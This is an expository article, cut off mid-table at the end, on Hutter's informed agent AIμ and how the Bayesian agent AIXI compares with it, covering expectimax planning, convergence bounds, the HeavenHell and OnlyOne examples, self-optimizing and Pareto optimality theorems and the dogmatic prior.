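# AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, and how AIXI compares with it

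## What AIμ is and how it chooses its actions

AIμ is an idealised decision-maker from the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first set out in 2000. It knows the true probabilities of its environment, written μ, and at every step it takes the action with the highest expected reward over the remaining time. People who build agents hardly ever know μ, so AIμ serves mainly as a benchmark. Hutter's better-known agent, AIXI, plans in the same way but does not know which environment it is in, so it uses a weighted average over all computable environments. The difference between the two agents' expected rewards is how much AIXI loses by not knowing μ.

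### Actions, percepts and value

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ. The percept consists of an observation oₜ, such as a camera image or the position on a chess board, and a reward rₜ, a number between 0 and 1. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far.

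A policy π is a rule that maps each history to an action, or to probabilities of actions. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the whole history and the latest action. The letter μ denotes the true environment, and ν denotes any candidate. Percepts cannot depend on later actions, but an environment can otherwise change its rules, hide most of its state, or respond to something the agent did a million cycles earlier. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of each possible history, which is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions in it and the environment's probabilities for the percepts in it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) still sets up the problem this way.

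The agent's aim is reward over time, and there are two usual ways to add it up. One gives the agent a finite lifetime of m cycles and sums the rewards. The other lets it run forever but discounts: the reward in cycle t gets a weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite total. If Γₜ is the sum of the weights from cycle t onwards, then the value of policy π in environment μ from history h is

V(π, μ, h) = (1/Γₜ) · expected value of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …), given h.

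Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. V\*(μ, h) is the highest value any policy can reach from h. A finite lifetime is the special case where the weight is 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterwards.

Discounting determines how far ahead the agent looks, and the effective horizon measures that distance. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines it as the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ is at most ε, so that rewards beyond the horizon carry at most a share ε of the remaining weight. With geometric discounting, each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, and the horizon stays constant as the agent ages. If that fraction is 0.99, the next 459 cycles always carry 99% of the remaining weight. With weights of 1/t², the horizon grows with age, and about half of the remaining weight lies within the next t cycles. Hutter compares this kind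 of growing horizon to that of people, who at age k seldom plan more than k years ahead.

### The definition and the formula

AIμ is the policy that maximises V(π, μ) from the start, when the history is still empty. This defines the agent in one stroke, but it compares whole policies and gives no hint of how to pick the next action. Hutter therefore gives an equivalent explicit form. In cycle k, after history h and with lifetime m, AIμ takes the action

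aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · μ(eₖ…eₘ | h, aₖ…aₘ).

The formula describes a tree of possible futures. The tree branches over actions on the agent's turns and over percepts on the environment's turns. The calculation takes the best of the actions (max) and averages over the percepts, weighted by their probabilities (Σ). Computer scientists call this expectimax. It resembles the minimax search of chess programs, but with chance in place of the opponent.

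One can also write a single cycle at a time and let the formula refer to itself:

V\*(μ, h) = max_a Σ_e μ(e | h, a) · [r + V\*(μ, hae)],

where hae is the history h followed by a and e, and V\* is 0 once the lifetime is over. (These are plain sums, undivided by the number of cycles left, which makes no difference to the choice.) A computer would start at the last cycle, where only the immediate reward counts, and work backwards.

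### An example with two cycles

Suppose the agent acts for two cycles. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 in the first cycle and 0.5 in the second, whatever the agent does then, for a total of 1.0. Action B gives only 0.2 in the first cycle but shows the agent how a fair coin landed. In the second cycle after B, the agent names a side and receives 1 if it matches the coin and 0 otherwise.

AIμ chooses by working backward from the last action. After B, the best second action is to name heads if the coin shows heads and tails if it shows tails, which earns 1 in either case. The average total reward over the two faces is ½ · (0.2 + 1) + ½ · (0.2 + 1) = 1.2, so AIμ takes B.

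A greedy agent, which looks only at the next reward, compares 0.5 with 0.2 and takes A. Hutter gives the example of a series of chess games in which the only reward comes at the end of a game, for a win. A greedy agent plays terribly there, and he expects it to play very badly even if the reward also counts the pieces on the board.

An agent can also make the less obvious mistake of planning both cycles but fixing its second action in advance. It expects "heads" to be right half the time, so it values B at 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and it too takes A. In the formula, this puts both maximisations before the averaging. The second maximisation belongs after the sum over the first percept, because the agent sees that percept before choosing its second action.

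The example also shows why the definition over whole policies agrees with the step-by-step formula. After B, a policy needs a reaction to each face of the coin, so there are four possible pairs of reactions. Always naming heads is worth 0.7 in total, and so is always naming tails; naming the opposite side is worth 0.2, and naming the same side is worth 1.2. Choosing the best reaction separately for each face gives the best of the four pairs. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), Hutter wrote out the proof for two remaining cycles. It uses the same fact, that the maximum over reaction functions of a sum over percepts equals the sum over percepts of separate maxima. He noted that longer lifetimes only make the notation messier.

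### Whole histories as states

The recursive formula is a Bellman equation, the basic tool of sequential decision theory, but Hutter makes the unusual choice of taking the complete history as the state. The probability μ(e | h, a) is then the probability of moving from one state to the next, and V\* is the usual value function. In the textbook setting, a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action, so the last observation serves as the state and the agent returns to the same states repeatedly.

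With this choice AIμ needs no assumption that the rules stay constant or that an observation reveals everything that matters. But no state ever recurs, because a history only grows. Hutter wrote in 2000, "Every moment in the universe is unique!" Even single percepts may never recur, since he assumes a lifetime of around 2³² cycles and some 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pairs of action and percept. This doesn't affect AIμ, which has nothing to estimate, but it is a serious problem for a learner, because ordinary reinforcement learning relies on a state space that is small or that some method of generalisation has made small.

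### What AIμ knows, and in what sense it is optimal

AIμ knows the probability of every percept after every history and action, including histories that will never occur. It does not know the outcomes of chance events in advance. If the coin in the example stayed covered until the second action was over, AIμ would itself value B at 0.7 and choose A. AIμ will also give up immediate reward to learn the outcome of a chance event when it expects the information to gain it more reward later. In the example, it gives up 0.3 of immediate reward by choosing B, which lets it see the coin.

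Hutter allows two readings of μ. The environment may be random, with μ as its law, or it may be deterministic, with μ describing someone's incomplete information about which deterministic environment it is. In the second case, for example, a coin already lies under a cup, and μ gives each face a probability of one half. The arithmetic is the same under both readings. Hutter adopts the first for AIμ, but the second matters for AIXI because it lets the same formula apply to an agent that is unsure which environment it is in.

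AIμ is optimal by definition, because the name refers to any policy with the highest expected reward in μ. Expected reward is an average over chance, so a worse policy can still earn more in a lucky run. There can also be more than one optimal policy. If two actions tie for the highest value, AIμ can take either.

A policy that is optimal from the start acts optimally on every history it can reach, but could do anything on the others. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses the stricter requirement that the policy attain V\* from all histories. AIμ must meet this requirement to work as a benchmark, because judging AIXI partway through its run means asking what AIμ would do from the history AIXI has reached, and AIμ might never have reached that history itself.

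The definition also depends on a sensible horizon. Hutter imagines an agent that can take l days of paid holiday after every √l consecutive days of unpaid work. With a lifetime of 110 days, AIμ works for the first 10 and collects reward on the remaining 100. Repeatedly working two days and resting four would bring in only about 73. The longer the lifetime, the later it is best to stop working. Without discounting, as the lifetime grows without limit, AIμ puts off its holiday forever and earns nothing, even though it knows μ. A theorem of Lattimore and Hutter guarantees that every environment has an optimal policy when rewards are discounted and there are finitely many actions and percepts, so the problem cannot arise under those conditions.

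### When a computer could run AIμ

If μ is computable and the actions, percepts and lifetime are all finite, a program can expand the tree, so Hutter concludes that AIμ is computable. The tree can still be too large to expand in practice. With two actions and two percepts, it has 4²⁰ paths, about 1.1 trillion, after 20 cycles.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that exact AIμ is only limit computable in general. This means there is a program whose answer eventually becomes the right one and stays there, but nothing signals that this has happened. The difficulty arises because a computable probability may be a real number that a program can only approximate ever more closely. If two actions differ in value, a close enough approximation will eventually show which is better. If they tie exactly, no approximation will ever show that they do.

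This problem doesn't arise if a nearly optimal policy is enough. For any ε above zero, a program can cut the tree off at the effective horizon, approximate the value of each action closely enough, and take the action with the highest estimate. The resulting policy's value is within ε of V\* from every history. This also works for an infinite discounted lifetime, as long as the discount weights are computable.

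### From μ to ξ: how AIXI arises

To get an agent that does not need μ, Hutter used Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of induction, which starts from a measure of simplicity called Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) print x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A typical random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. No program can compute K exactly for every string, but a program can approximate K(x) from above by finding shorter and shorter programs that print x.

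Solomonoff turned this into a universal prior. Feed the machine a program made of fair coin flips, and ask how probable it is that the output begins with x. A particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so strings with short programs get most of the probability. Hutter extended the idea to programs that read actions and return percepts. Such a program is a deterministic environment, and again it gets the weight 2^(−ℓ). Up to a constant factor, the result equals a weighted average over probabilistic environments:

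ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

This is the Bayes mixture ξ. The sum runs over all (semi)computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can compute or at least approximate from below. The same formula works for any smaller class of environments and any prior weights above zero. An agent that maximises expected reward in some such mixture is an AIξ. AIXI is the AIξ for the full class with a universal prior, and it takes the action

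aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₖ…eₘ | h, aₖ…aₘ).

Only one letter has changed. No separate learning rule appears, because conditioning ξ on the history does the learning. Take two candidates with prior weights 0.8 and 0.2, and suppose that the first gave the percept that has just arrived a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.9. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the weights shift to about 0.31 and 0.69. A candidate that ruled the percept out drops to zero. The value of a policy in ξ is the average of its values in all the candidates under these updated weights:

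V(π, ξ, h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h).

AIXI maximises expected reward under ξ, as AIμ does under μ. Like AIμ, it is optimal by definition, but in a world that draws an environment at random from the prior and then runs it. Its actual rewards come from μ. Hutter hopes that replacing μ with ξ does little harm because, for any computable μ, the predictions of ξ converge to those of μ on the history that the agent actually produces. AIXI may still fail to match AIμ, and its behaviour depends on which universal Turing machine defines the weights.

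AIXI lacks some of AIμ's tidiness. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal Turing machine. If a program could compute AIXI, a computable environment could run a copy of that program and give the agent reward 0 as long as it does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever after its first departure. AIXI would come to predict, correctly, that it will receive no reward if it continues as it is, and its expected reward under the mixture ξ would approach zero. But ξ gives every computable environment a fixed positive weight, so the value of departing would be at least this environment's weight. AIXI would then have to depart from what AIXI does, which is a contradiction.

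Some programs also stop producing output, so the probabilities in ξ can add up to less than one. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends. Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite lifetime counted only futures that go on forever. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives a tiny reward ε and then zero reward forever. An agent using the original definition chooses the second action. The recursive definition of value avoids this problem by counting all rewards. For AIμ the two definitions agree, because its environment never ends.

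### The names, and AIμ as a working benchmark

Both agents first appear in Hutter's report of April 2000, which uses "credit" where he later wrote "reward". He did not present the case of known μ as new, calling it "the essence of sequential decision theory" in a notation he needed for what followed. His new step was to replace μ with ξ, which gave what he called the AIξ model. A footnote advised readers to "speak 'aixi' and write AIXI without Greek letters". A paper on self-optimizing and Pareto-optimal policies followed in 2002, and his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* in 2005. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents the ideas in the same order: Bellman's equation solves the problem when the true probabilities are known, a Bayesian replaces them with a mixture when they are not, and Solomonoff supplies the mixture's weights.

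In his 2003 text, Hutter calls AIμ the "optimal informed decision-maker" and contrasts it with a learner such as AIXI. "Informed" means the agent knows μ from the start. Statisticians make the same comparison when they measure a predictor against one that knows the true distribution. Later papers often spell out the Greek letters. AIMU is the optimal policy for a true environment μ whose probabilities add up to one, and AINU is the optimal policy for any environment ν in the class, including those that may end. AIXI is thus a special case of AINU but not of AIMU.

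AIμ has also had a practical use. Aslanides's 2016 thesis, *AIXIJS*, presents browser software that runs small versions of these agents. Its standard test is a ten-by-ten maze of tiles with one dispenser, which gives a reward with probability 0.75 when the agent stands on it. Aslanides plots the average reward of AIμ, which knows where the dispenser is, beside that of an AIξ that starts with a candidate environment for each possible location. He also uses AIμ to test the planner. The software cannot expand the whole tree, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some of the branches. With very few samples, even AIμ never reaches the dispenser. Since AIμ already knows the maze, the fault must lie in the search.

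## When a learner can match AIμ: Hutter's convergence theorem and its limits

A learning agent could match AIμ in four respects. Its predictions could approach the true probabilities, its estimate of what its own policy will earn could become accurate, it could take the actions AIμ would take, and it could earn as much as AIμ. Good predictions don't guarantee the rest, as a choice between two buttons shows.

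Button A always gives a reward of 0.6. Button B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and AIξ assigns the first case a prior weight of only 0.01. Each cycle has 0.99 times the discount weight of the one before. Pressing A forever has a value of 0.6. Pressing B once and staying with it only if it gives 1 has an expected value of 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0.99 · 0.6, or about 0.598. (One 0.99 is the probability that B gives 0, and the other is the share of the discount weight left after the first cycle.) So AIξ presses A and learns nothing about B. In the next cycle it faces the same choice with the same weights on B's two cases, so it presses A forever.

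If B does give a reward, AIμ earns 1 in every cycle and AIξ earns 0.6. Yet AIξ has never made a wrong prediction about a button it pressed, and its estimate of its own future earnings is exactly right.

### Predictions converge for the actions the agent takes

Solomonoff proved that his universal mixture learns to predict any sequence with computable probabilities. In 2000 Hutter extended the proof to agents. The mixture ξ is a sum that includes the term w(μ) · μ, so ξ assigns any history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ assigns it. Therefore ln(μ/ξ) is at most ln(1/w(μ)), which is K(μ) · ln 2 for the universal prior. This logarithm is also a sum with one term per cycle, and the expected value of each term is at least twice the expected squared difference between the probabilities that μ and ξ assign to the percept. Over an infinite lifetime, the expected squared differences thus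 add up to at most ½ · ln 2 · K(μ), or about 3.5 for an environment of 10 bits. Because this total is finite, the differences go to zero with probability one.

Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" because this proof works no matter how the agent chooses them. But for the same reason, the result covers only percepts that follow actions the agent actually takes.

The agent's estimate of its own expected reward converges too. If a policy π produces the history h in the true environment μ, and the agent discounts its rewards, then V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) goes to zero with probability one as h grows. This on-policy convergence holds for every policy and every μ in the class, but it does not guarantee that V(π, μ, h) is large. Another policy could have a much higher value, and if ξ undervalues that policy, the agent may never try it and so never correct the estimate.

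In 2000, Hutter wrote that the convergence of ξ made him confident that AIξ's actions could converge to those of AIμ, at least for a bounded horizon. By 2003 he was warning that convergence of the predictions is not enough, for two reasons. If two actions have almost equal value, a tiny error in ξ can change which one the agent chooses, though such a mistake loses little value. The serious problem is that the agent needs good predictions for the actions it rejects in order to choose well.

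He therefore defined a class of environments in which this difficulty cannot arise. An environment is "uniform" if the error of ξ on any alternative action is less than some constant c times its error on the action taken. As the agent learns about the actions it takes, it also learns about the others at a comparable rate. Hutter says one can show that, in uniform environments with a bounded horizon, AIξ's departures from AIμ's choices that reduce its reward become rare. The two-button environment is not uniform, because the error is zero on A and 0.99 on B, and no constant times zero exceeds 0.99. Hutter concedes that some relevant environments are not uniform either.

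### HeavenHell: one decision that settles everything

Comparing the agents' rewards also requires choosing where AIμ starts. It can act from the first cycle, with its own history, or take over from the learner partway through, with the learner's history. Hutter's HeavenHell example shows how much the results of these two comparisons can differ.

In each of two environments, the agent's choice of left or right in the first cycle determines its reward in every cycle. In the first environment, left brings a reward of 1 per cycle and right brings 0. In the second, the rewards are reversed. Suppose AIξ gives the first environment a prior weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. Over m cycles, it expects a total reward of 0.6m from going left and 0.4m from going right, so it goes left. It earns m in the first environment and 0 in the second, while AIμ earns m in both.

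No other learner could do much better. A learner that goes left with probability p earns pm on average in one environment and (1 − p)m in the other. The two amounts add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or less. A longer life doesn't help, because the loss grows in proportion to m.

If AIμ takes over in the second cycle, after AIξ has gone the wrong way, AIμ earns nothing either. So measured on its own history, AIξ made one mistake and has acted optimally since.

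Hutter defines D as the expected number of cycles in which AIξ acts differently from how AIμ would act after the history AIξ has produced. A refinement weights each difference by the value it loses, so that choosing between equally good actions doesn't count. If D divided by the number of cycles goes to zero, AIξ can asymptotically learn the environment. In HeavenHell D is at most 1, and Hutter thinks this is fair: "One shouldn't blame somebody too much who makes a single wrong decision" without the information to make a correct one. With the two buttons, AIμ would press B in every cycle, so D grows by 1 each cycle and AIξ fails the test.

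This standard is lenient, since an agent can meet it even after an early mistake that permanently limits its future reward. Hutter claimed that AIξ with a growing horizon would meet it in every environment "of relevance", but offered no proof. Laurent Orseau later found computable environments in which AIXI's gap to V\* on its own history never closes. The strong and weak forms of asymptotic optimality that Lattimore and Hutter defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) also evaluate a learner on its own history.

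### OnlyOne: the price of having to search

A learner can also make many errors even when none of them is irreversible. In Hutter's OnlyOne example, one action out of many always earns 1 and all the others always earn 0. With 1,024 actions, the learner can only try them one after another, and whatever order it chooses, the correct action comes last in some environment. In that environment the learner makes 1,023 errors, while AIμ makes none.

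Picking one action out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so K(μ) is about 10. In pure sequence prediction, an environment of that complexity is far cheaper to learn. If L_μ is the expected total loss of a predictor that knows μ, and L_ξ that of the universal predictor, then

L_ξ − L_μ ≤ 2 · ln 2 · K(μ) + 2 · √(L_μ · ln 2 · K(μ)).

At 10 bits, the bound is about 14 errors when the informed predictor makes none. If the sequence is noisy and even the informed predictor makes 1,000 errors, the bound allows about 180 more. At 20 bits, the figures are roughly 28 errors in noiseless prediction and over a million in OnlyOne.

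The gap arises because a predictor sees the correct symbol after every guess, even a wrong one, whereas an agent in OnlyOne sees only that its action failed, which rules out one of 1,024 candidates. Hutter concludes that 2 to the power K(μ) is the best general bound on errors that depends on complexity alone. This bound is useless for the agents he has in mind, because he assumes a lifetime of around 2³² cycles, and an action of more than 32 bits could take longer than that to find.

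The bound can become useful again if the agent's percepts contain information about μ, because only the remaining complexity then counts. If an early observation reveals 7 of the 10 bits, only 8 actions are left and the agent makes at most 7 errors in its search. Hutter uses a similar argument for supervised learning, where a teacher supplies examples.

### The self-optimizing theorem

In OnlyOne, unlike in HeavenHell, a learner can limit its loss to a finite amount of reward. Over a million cycles, 1,023 errors lose about 0.1% of the reward, and this share falls as the lifetime grows. So some policy approaches AIμ's average reward in every OnlyOne environment, even when the average includes the first cycle, but no policy does so in both HeavenHell environments.

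In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter based a theorem on this distinction. A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the optimal average in every one of them as the lifetime m grows. (Strictly, there is one policy for each m.) Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimizing for a class, then so is the AIξ for that class, with any prior weights above zero.

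The proof is short. Call the self-optimizing policy the rival, π̃, and write all values as total rewards over m cycles. AIξ has the highest value in ξ, which is the prior-weighted sum of its values in the separate environments, so this sum is at least the rival's. Therefore

w(μ) · [V\*(μ) − V(AIξ, μ)] ≤ Σ_ν w(ν) · [V\*(ν) − V(AIξ, ν)] ≤ Σ_ν w(ν) · [V\*(ν) − V(π̃, ν)].

The first step holds because no term of the sum is negative, so one term can't exceed the whole. The second holds because AIξ's weighted sum is at least the rival's. Dividing by w(μ) shows that AIξ's loss in the true environment is at most 1/w(μ) times the rival's average loss over the class.

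We now divide by m and let m grow. The rival's loss per cycle goes to zero in each environment, and so does the weighted average, even for an infinite class. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if all but finitely many environments have a total weight of 0.001, they contribute at most 0.001 to the average, and the contribution of the others goes to zero. Since w(μ) is fixed, AIξ's loss per cycle also goes to zero.

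Suppose that μ has a weight of 0.01 and the rival loses at most √m over m cycles in every environment. Over a million cycles the rival loses at most 1,000, and the theorem guarantees that AIξ loses at most 100 times as much, which is 100,000, or 0.1 per cycle. Over 10¹⁰ cycles the guarantee is 0.001 per cycle. With a universal prior, the factor is 2 to the power K(μ) instead of 100. For an environment of 30 bits that is over a billion, so the guarantee may be too weak to be informative over any realistic lifetime.

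AIξ's actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. In OnlyOne with equal prior weights, a rival that works through the list loses 511.5 on average, and multiplying by 1,024 gives a bound of 523,776. But AIξ also works through the untried actions, so it never loses more than 1,023.

### One agent that improves with age

Hutter considers it a drawback that this version compares agents built for longer and longer lifetimes and does not show that any single agent gets better as it ages. He therefore proved a second version for an agent that discounts its rewards and lives forever. The comparison is now on the agent's own history h, and the claim is that V\*(μ, h) − V(AIξ, μ, h) goes to zero with probability one. The rival policy can be different in each cycle.

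The same inequalities hold with the updated weights w(ν | h) in place of the prior ones. The factor then becomes 1/w(μ | h), which could in principle grow without limit if misleading percepts kept reducing the weight of the true environment μ.

Hutter rules this out by tracking how 1/w(μ | h) changes with each cycle. Suppose μ has weight 0.2 and the only alternative has weight 0.8. There are two possible percepts. The first has probability 0.9 under μ and 0.1 under the alternative, and the second has probability 0.1 under μ and 0.9 under the alternative. The inverse weight starts at 5. If μ is true, it falls to about 1.44 with probability 0.9 and rises to 37 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is still 5. In general, if μ is true, the expected inverse weight after the next cycle is never higher than the current one. By a theorem of probability theory, a nonnegative quantity with this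 property converges to a finite limit with probability one. The weight of μ therefore stays above some positive number, although how low it goes depends on which percepts occur.

In this version, the premise requires that, for every candidate ν, the rival approach V\*(ν, h) on the histories that AIξ produces in the true environment, not just on the rival's own histories. Hutter notes that one usually has to prove the premise for all sequences of actions, because it is hard to know in advance which actions AIξ will take.

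In the two-button example, a rival that presses B in the first cycle and then keeps to the better button is optimal from the second cycle onwards. But AIξ's history contains only presses of A, so a rival that takes over from that history, at any age, still has to test B. With the discount factor of 0.99, one cycle carries 1% of the remaining weight, so testing B loses 0.006 if B gives no reward. Not testing it loses 0.4 if B gives a reward. Neither loss shrinks as the agent ages, so the premise fails and the theorem does not apply.

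### Ergodic Markov environments

Hutter mainly applies his theorem to Markov decision processes, where the last observation is the state. He calls such an environment ergodic if at least one policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. HeavenHell is not ergodic, because no policy can leave hell.

For a finite lifetime of m cycles, a simple rival is self-optimizing here. It acts at random for the first m^(2/3) cycles, estimates the transition probabilities from what it has seen, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. The random phase takes up a fraction m^(−1/3) of the lifetime. The estimation error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of random cycles, which is again m^(−1/3), and the later loss per cycle is of the same order. The random phase lasts 10,000 cycles (1%) in a lifetime of a million cycles, and a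 million cycles (0.1%) in a lifetime of a billion.

By the theorem, AIξ is also self-optimizing for any finite or countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes, even though it has no built-in random phase. If the class is finite, AIξ's loss per cycle falls at least as fast as m^(−1/3). Hutter gives no rate for infinite classes, because the constant in front of m^(−1/3) differs between environments and may have no upper limit.

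That constant can be enormous. Suppose there are ten states in a row, and in each state one of two buttons leads to the next state while the other leads back to the start. An agent pressing at random has a 1 in 512 chance of getting from one end to the other on each attempt. With thirty states, the chance is about 1 in 537 million.

In the discounted version, the ratio of each cycle's weight to the previous one must approach 1, so the effective horizon grows without limit. Weights of 1/k² meet this condition, but geometric weights don't. With a growing horizon, a rival can forget everything and explore from scratch at any age, and the exploration takes up a share of the remaining weight that approaches zero as the rival ages.

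The two buttons illustrate this, since they form an ergodic Markov decision process with a single state. Testing B now is better than testing it one cycle later when the next cycle's weight is more than 0.59/0.594, or about 99.33%, of the current cycle's. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ratio stays at 99%, below that threshold. With weights of 1/k², the ratio first exceeds the threshold in cycle 296, when AIξ presses B, finds that it gives reward, and keeps pressing it.

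Hutter described this as the first purely Bayesian policy of this kind that is self-optimizing for ergodic Markov decision processes. He believed the result was new even for bandits, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. He also listed other classes that have self-optimizing policies, including repeated games, prediction problems and some environments where the agent cannot observe the full state, but left the proofs to other work.

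### Why the theorem does not cover AIXI

AIXI's class contains every computable environment, including both HeavenHell environments, which have very short programs. No policy is self-optimizing for a class that contains these two, so AIXI's class does not satisfy the premise of the 2002 theorem. Hutter wrote in 2003 that no universal model can be self-optimizing in general. His *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes only "a variant of AIXI" as self-optimizing.

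Other papers have been less careful about the theorem's condition. Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003) reports the theorem with its condition, but a few pages later calls AIXI the first general, asymptotically optimal reinforcement learner. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes AIXI as self-optimising without mentioning the condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists self-optimisation among the properties that AIXI inherits from other Bayesian agents, alongside Pareto optimality, which Hutter proved in the same 2002 paper.

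The discounted version doesn't help AIXI either. HeavenHell alone would do no harm, because its one important choice is over after the first cycle. But other traps can remain a danger for as long as the agent lives. Suppose we add a third environment to the two buttons, in which A gives a reward of 0.6 until the agent presses B, and every reward after that is 0. A rival that takes over after a long run of A must either press B, and lose all later reward if this is the trap, or never press B, and lose 0.4 if B gives a reward. A growing horizon doesn't reduce either loss.

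A trap in the mixture matters even if the true environment has none. Suppose B really gives a reward of 1, and AIξ assigns a weight of 0.01 each to this case and the trap. With the remaining 0.98 on the case where B gives no reward, testing B is worth at most 0.01 · 1 + 0.98 · 0.6 = 0.598. AIξ therefore keeps pressing A under any discounting, although the same agent without the trap in its mixture would have found the better button in cycle 296. The theorem's condition applies to the whole class in the mixture, so the theorem gives AIXI no guarantee even in an ergodic Markov environment. Whether AIXI tests B depends on the relative weights of the trap and the case where B gives 1 in its prior, and Leike and Hutter argue in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that acting on such a prior can preserve its bias indefinitely.

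## Pareto optimality and the choice of prior

Hutter also proved in his 2002 paper that AIξ is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. The theorem puts no conditions on the class of environments, so it covers AIXI.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a rival π̃ did at least as well as AIξ everywhere and better somewhere. A policy's value in ξ is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, and every weight is above zero, so the rival's average would be strictly higher:

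V(π̃, ξ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V(π̃, ν) > Σ_ν w(ν) · V(AIξ, ν) = V(AIξ, ξ).

But AIξ has the highest value in ξ by definition, so there is no such rival.

Hutter presented Pareto optimality only as "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal". It doesn't exclude a rival that is slightly worse in one environment and much better in many others, and in practice one might prefer that rival. He therefore proved a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality. For every rival π̃,

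Σ_ν w(ν) · [V(AIξ, ν) − V(π̃, ν)] ≥ 0.

The left side equals V(AIξ, ξ) − V(π̃, ξ), which cannot be negative. So another policy's weighted gains over AIξ in some environments never exceed its weighted losses in the others.

The weights affect how much a rival can gain in one environment for a given loss in another. Suppose a rival loses 0.01 in one environment of 10 bits and gains in only one other. Under the universal prior, it can gain at most 0.0003 if the other environment has 5 bits, but as much as 0.32 if it has 15. AIμ is a rival of this kind, since it does at least as well as AIξ in μ and may do worse elsewhere. If μ is complex, AIμ can have a large advantage there without contradicting the theorem.

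### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In a small class of environments, plain Pareto optimality does exclude some bad policies. Each OnlyOne environment, for example, rewards a single action. A policy that tries the first action twice before moving on wastes a cycle whenever that action is wrong. A policy that moves on after one failure does equally well if the first action is right, and better in all the other OnlyOne environments.

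This argument fails for AIXI's class, which is so large that it also contains an environment where the agent's first action earns 0 at first. Repeating that action then earns 1 forever, while doing anything else earns 0 forever. The stubborn policy earns more than the rival there, so the rival no longer beats it across the class.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that one can build such an environment for any policy π and any rival π̃. If π̃ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one, the two policies must act differently after some history that both can reach, while some discount weight remains. Let h′ be the first such history, with k − 1 cycles. After h′, π takes an action a, and π̃ takes a different one.

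The new environment first replays the percepts of h′, whatever the agent does. If the agent takes action a in cycle k, every reward from then on is 1, and otherwise 0. Both policies earn the same amount in the first k − 1 cycles. After that, π earns reward 1 in every cycle and π̃ earns nothing, so π's value is higher by Γₖ/Γ₁. This contradicts the assumption that π̃ does at least as well as π in every environment.

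The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. It therefore belongs to AIXI's class, and every policy is Pareto optimal in that class. Leike and Hutter call such an environment a "buddy environment" because the policy earns more reward in it than a challenger does. Buddy environments need only finitely many states, so every policy is also Pareto optimal in any smaller class that contains them. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random.

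Pareto optimality doesn't show that a policy performs nearly as well as AIμ. If button A always gives reward 1 in the true environment and button B always gives 0, a policy that always presses B gets the least possible reward, yet it is as Pareto optimal as AIXI. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal remains true, but every other policy is also Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments.

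### A prior that threatens hell

Balanced Pareto optimality distinguishes between policies, but only relative to a particular set of weights, and AIXI's weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter showed how to construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any given policy.

Start with any universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π, and a small number ε. Define a "hell" environment that gives the same percepts as ξ as long as the agent follows π, and reward 0 forever after the first departure. This environment is in AIXI's class, because π is computable and a program can approximate ξ from below. The new mixture is

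ξ′ = ½ · hell + (ε/2) · ξ.

It is still universal, since each environment keeps at least ε/2 times its old weight. (The weights add up to less than one, which the definition allows.)

While the agent follows π, hell and ξ assign the same probability to every percept, so percepts don't change their relative weights. Hell's share of the total weight stays at ½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε), and ξ's stays at ε/(1 + ε). Following π has value V(π, ξ, h) under both. Departing from π earns 0 in hell and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Therefore, whenever V(π, ξ, h) is above ε, the only optimal action is the one π takes.

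Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. Consider a choice between two arms of a slot machine, where arm A always pays 0.4 and arm B always pays 0.9. Let π be the policy of always pulling A, set ε to 0.1, and suppose ξ's estimate of π's value stays above 0.1.

| | Weight | Value of staying on A | Value of trying B |
|---|---|---|---|
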